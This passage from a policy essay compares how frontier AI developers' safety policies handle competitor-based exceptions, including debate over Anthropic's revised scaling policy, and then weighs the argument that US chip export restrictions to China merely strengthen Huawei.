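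A rival's release can justify publishing a new model's weights only if the two models are similar in the dangerous skill. Kimi K3 led at building web pages but not at attacking browsers, so its release would not have justified publishing the weights of a model that was better at attacking browsers. Even a similarly skilled new model can be cheaper to run or easier to adapt than the public one. A rival model that people can use only through its developer's website isn't equivalent to one with published weights, because the developer can block users or withdraw it.

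Comparing each new model only with those already available can hide a large increase in danger. Suppose each new open-weight model is 5 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, and its developer calls the difference negligible. After ten releases, the danger has grown by 63 percent. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, would reveal the growth.

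### The nine questions

The questions drawn from tort and merger law show where these policies are specific and where they leave a company room to choose the answer that suits it. The table covers only the provisions about competitors and gives the dates of the policy versions that contain them.

| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meta, February 2025 |
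|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would act instead? | Relevant competitors | Another frontier developer | Other public models, or the whole field | Anyone |
| When? | "Soon", undefined | Already | Already, for public models | No date |
| Would the harm be the same? | Must compare models and safeguards | Overall risk must not meaningfully rise | Capabilities must be about equal | Same catastrophic scenario |
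| Is the other actor at fault? | Assumes weaker safeguards | Assumes weaker safeguards | Assumes weaker security | Makes no difference |
| Is the other actor independent? | No requirement to check | No requirement to check | No requirement to check | No requirement to check |
| Is there a less harmful alternative? | Must report efforts to get regulation | Must stay more protective than the rival | Not covered | Not covered |
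| Who has to prove the claim? | Anthropic, but the promise to delay needs proof of a lead | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated |
| What would show it to be false? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| When must someone check again? | Every three to six months | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest about evidence, and Anthropic's policy requires the most procedure. None of the four policies requires the company to check whether the rival depends on its own models, although leading developers have an obvious reason to check because rivals may be distilling their models. None requires the company to specify in advance what would prove its claim about the rival wrong. Anthropic could fix this by forecasting in each Risk Report which competitors will reach a given capability and by what date, then scoring those forecasts in the next report. After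 two or three reports, its board would know how far to trust the company's claims about rivals.

### Was Anthropic right to change its policy?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

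In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who took a job there because the company had promised to stop if necessary can't get back the years they spent there. He thinks the new policy's exact wording matters less because its basic principle is flexibility.

Karnofsky is right that the old policy had an exception, but Anthropic didn't use it. The exception required that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It rewrote the commitment based on a forecast. A company may reasonably change a policy that it expects to become harmful, and doing so openly is better than quietly breaking it. But readers now know that Anthropic may revise its new promises before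 their conditions are met.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. This is the difference between marginal and absolute risk. Anthropic's policy at least requires the company to assess absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. A company that adds little to a large danger has a case for continuing, but also a strong reason to want rules that bind everyone.

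Promises that depend on competitors can help bring such rules about. In an assurance game, where each lab prefers to pause if the other does, "we will stop if you stop" may be more useful than an unconditional promise to stop, because it gives the other lab a reason to agree. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors comes close, but Anthropic requires strong evidence about all of them and doesn't explain how they could supply it. Companies could accept an offer that named them and had an outside evaluator confirm that each had paused.

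## Selling AI chips to China

Governments make inevitability claims too. American officials who defend selling AI chips to China argue that if American companies don't supply the Chinese market, Huawei and other Chinese companies will, and will grow stronger by doing so. This claim is easier to check than one about a rival lab's plans, because analysts can estimate how many chips Huawei makes and how well they work.

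Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). White House AI adviser David Sacks told The Daily Wire that Huawei would want "all American chips to be banned in China" so it could dominate its home market and then the world's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked of getting China addicted to American technology, an approach that ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* contrasts with restricting China's computing power.

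These arguments merge two claims. One is that China would get equivalent computing power anyway. The other is that withholding chips speeds up China's own chip industry, so that China has more computing power later. Either can be true without the other. For example, China could be badly short of chips today and invest more in making them because of the shortage.

### From the H20 to the H200

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded by designing the H20, a weaker chip that stayed within the limits. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Nvidia sold hundreds of thousands of them, earning $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The department reversed itself in July, but Chinese authorities, citing security concerns, told companies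 not to buy the chip. Brookings reports that Nvidia sold no H20s after the reversal and stopped making them.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China (Fortune, 2025). The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. It belongs to Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, and Trump kept the newer Blackwell chips off limits.

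The Commerce Department put the decision into effect on January 15 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had refused licences for such chips by default, but would now judge each application separately. Nvidia had to show that the exports wouldn't delay American orders, and could send China no more than half as many H200s as it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples. The government also collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the country.

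Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May none had bought any. Beijing then loosened its import restrictions slightly. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes the first deliveries. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. Unnamed sources said about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting Beijing's permission.

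On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on October 25, but was no longer shipping them. She didn't explain why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). That revenue is too small to account for the whole Hong Kong stockpile, since it would mean a price of only $4,000 a chip. Nvidia may have recorded the other sales in a different quarter, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile.

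Two days later, a new American rule closed off another route for Chinese companies, which had been renting American chips in data centers abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

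### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia produce, measured in "H100 equivalents". The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip with the same processor as the H200 but less memory.

| Year | Huawei's AI chips | Huawei's output, in H100 equivalents | Nvidia's output, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | Not given | Not given (4.5 million chips) |
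| 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 2028, if Huawei gets advanced memory only from Chinese makers | Not given | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |
| 2030, on optimistic assumptions | Not given | 12 to 18 million | Not given |

Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026 but less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is only 6 percent. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank IFP, forecast that all Chinese companies together would make 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as the United States. The estimates differ by a factor of two or more, but that matters little when the gap between Chinese and American production is this large. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, add to China's total, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

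High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on China's AI chip production for now. It consists of stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It estimates that half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use slower memory, about a third use stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks, and only 240,000 use Chinese-made stacks.

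Manufacturing is the other limit. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan. IFP calculates that the H200 has about a third more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, depends more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Huawei made the processors smaller, probably because too many of the large ones SMIC makes are defective. The 950 has about half the processing power of an H100 for calculations with 8-bit numbers, which are common in AI training.

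### Would China have had the computing power anyway?

People who think China would get the computing power anyway can point to several sources besides Huawei. Chinese companies rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Huawei makes up for its weak chips by connecting many of them, with 384 in a system already on sale and 8,192 in another due this year. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, and the model trails the best American ones by months rather than years.

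But Huawei can replace the Nvidia chips that the United States withholds only by making more chips than it otherwise would, and it can't do that quickly while it is short of memory. If the United States withholds 100,000 H200s and Huawei's output stays the same, Huawei has replaced none of them, even if it sells every chip it makes and raises its prices.

The Hong Kong stockpile alone has about two-thirds as much processing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year. IFP estimated that without sales or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made computing power as China in 2026. If it sold China unlimited H200s, it would have between slightly more than China and seven times as much.

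Prices also suggest that Chinese buyers couldn't easily find substitutes. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Buyers wouldn't pay that if Huawei's chips did the same job at the old price. But this figure comes from one unnamed person, and demand for AI was rising fast, so prices would have risen somewhat even without a shortage of substitutes. DeepSeek's experience is more direct evidence. It tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, but couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

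Most of the other routes also depend on American technology. Rented chips, smuggled chips and weaker graphics cards all come from Nvidia or its American competitors, so their use shows that the controls have gaps, not that China can do without American suppliers. Washington can close some of these gaps, as it tried to do in November. Brookings doubts that this would hurt China much, because it considers the reported evasion marginal and thinks Chinese chips are now good enough for most commercial and military uses. They may be good enough to run existing models, but it is harder to believe that they are good enough to train the next ones.

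China's own import limits are a better argument than Huawei's output for thinking that the American decision mattered little in 2026. Beijing was prepared to admit perhaps 200,000 H200s, so if Washington had refused to sell any, China would have lost at most that many, equal to a bit less than a quarter of Huawei's production. That loss would have been substantial but far smaller than IFP feared. The number could rise suddenly, though, if Beijing released the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

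### Have the controls strengthened Chinese chipmakers?

Huawei's history is their best evidence. The first Trump administration cut the company off from American technology in 2019. Four years later, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Brookings argues that Chinese officials learned from the H20 episode that Washington could take away any chip their companies came to rely on.

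The controls may help Huawei most with its software, which is years behind Nvidia's and makes its chips hard for programmers to use. Epoch AI suggests that as the controls push Chinese labs onto Huawei's chips, the labs will find faults in the software, Huawei will fix them, and the better software will attract more labs. Epoch thinks this process has barely begun, since Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

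Chinese chipmakers' market share is weaker evidence than it looks that they could replace Nvidia's chips, because their share can rise while China's total supply falls. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate sales for Chinese AI servers, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a similar forecast. But suppose Nvidia sells China 80 units of computing power and Huawei sells 20. If Nvidia leaves and Huawei grows to 30, Huawei's share rises from 20 percent to 100 percent while China's supply falls by 70 percent.

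It is also unclear how much of the growth the controls caused. China's government set ambitious targets for making its own chips in 2015, well before the controls. In the case Brookings uses as a comparison, Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years so that a Chinese network could develop, although no export controls limited foreign payment services. They might have protected Huawei in the same way without chip controls. More orders also can't raise Huawei's output much while it is short of memory and manufacturing equipment. The US restricts exports of both, so its chip controls may encourage Chinese chipmakers while its equipment controls slow them down.

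Nobody can observe how Huawei would have developed without the controls. They probably sped up its development somewhat, especially in software, but no one has shown that the effect is large.

Selling chips now might not weaken Huawei, even if the controls did strengthen it. Sacks had hoped that selling "not the best but lagging chips" would take customers from Huawei. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said the Chinese government had figured this out and wasn't allowing the chips in (Asianet Newsable). He told Bloomberg that China wanted "semiconductor independence" (Transport Topics, *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*). The plan needed Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing had already refused the H20. If it refused because earlier controls had destroyed its trust, that supports the acceleration claim as an account of the past but makes selling chips a poor remedy.

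### Who gains, and what else could they have tried

Nvidia has an interest in the argument, since Huang valued China's data center market at $50 billion in 2025. The government gained tariff revenue. Supporters of the controls have interests too. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up and the controls should stay. He worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden while it was tightening the controls.

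Some of the best evidence comes from Huawei itself. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that it could not meet demand. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a report in which Huawei's chief executive said that Americans were exaggerating the company's achievements in AI chips. Such statements rarely win a company customers, although Huawei might hope that looking weak would spare it further restrictions.

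American officials never had to prove their claim. When the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy in January, it made no finding about what Chinese companies could supply. Its regulations already allowed case-by-case review where an uncontrolled foreign product performs the same function, but the bureau wrote a separate provision for the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, said only that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The law exempted the change from public comment, so the bureau didn't have to answer critics in advance, and it avoided the scrutiny that defeated the government's claim about replacement coal.

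Officials tried some less risky options. They offered the weaker H20 first and limited the number of H200s. But in January they didn't compare selling chips with renting them from data centers abroad. Like selling, renting would keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software. The data center's owner could also cut off their access if relations got worse, though it couldn't take back a model they had already trained. Ten months later the government restricted renting as well.

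### When the answer could change

The claim that China would have had equivalent computing power anyway is false for 2025 and 2026, and is very likely to stay false through 2028. Huawei is trying to shorten that period. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), and Huawei has brought the training version forward by nine months. But a faster chip still needs memory, and Nvidia is improving too. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei spent over $40 billion smuggling in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

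Partial replacement is already happening and will probably grow. By 2030, on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei's annual output of computing power could be more than half of Nvidia's in 2026. Huawei also plans to start stacking its processors' circuits in layers that year, which could make up for some of SMIC's disadvantages. Nobody can say much about the 2030s with confidence.

Any acceleration would also matter mainly in those later years, so the controls may trade a Chinese shortage now for a stronger Chinese industry later. Timothy B. Lee, a technology writer whom Brookings quotes, said that an earlier and broader set of controls seemed "optimized for a world where transformative AI emerges within 3–5 years". The shortage is worth a lot if the next few years matter most, but a stronger Huawei in 2035 could outweigh it if AI develops slowly. The controls would have to account for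 more than half of what Huawei is expected to make with Chinese memory in 2028 to make up for the Hong Kong stockpile in that year alone, though any such gain could recur every year.

Officials who want to use the argument again can watch CXMT, China's largest memory maker. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 55,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2027, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. If CXMT is far ahead of that schedule, Huawei could become a real substitute sooner than Epoch AI expects.
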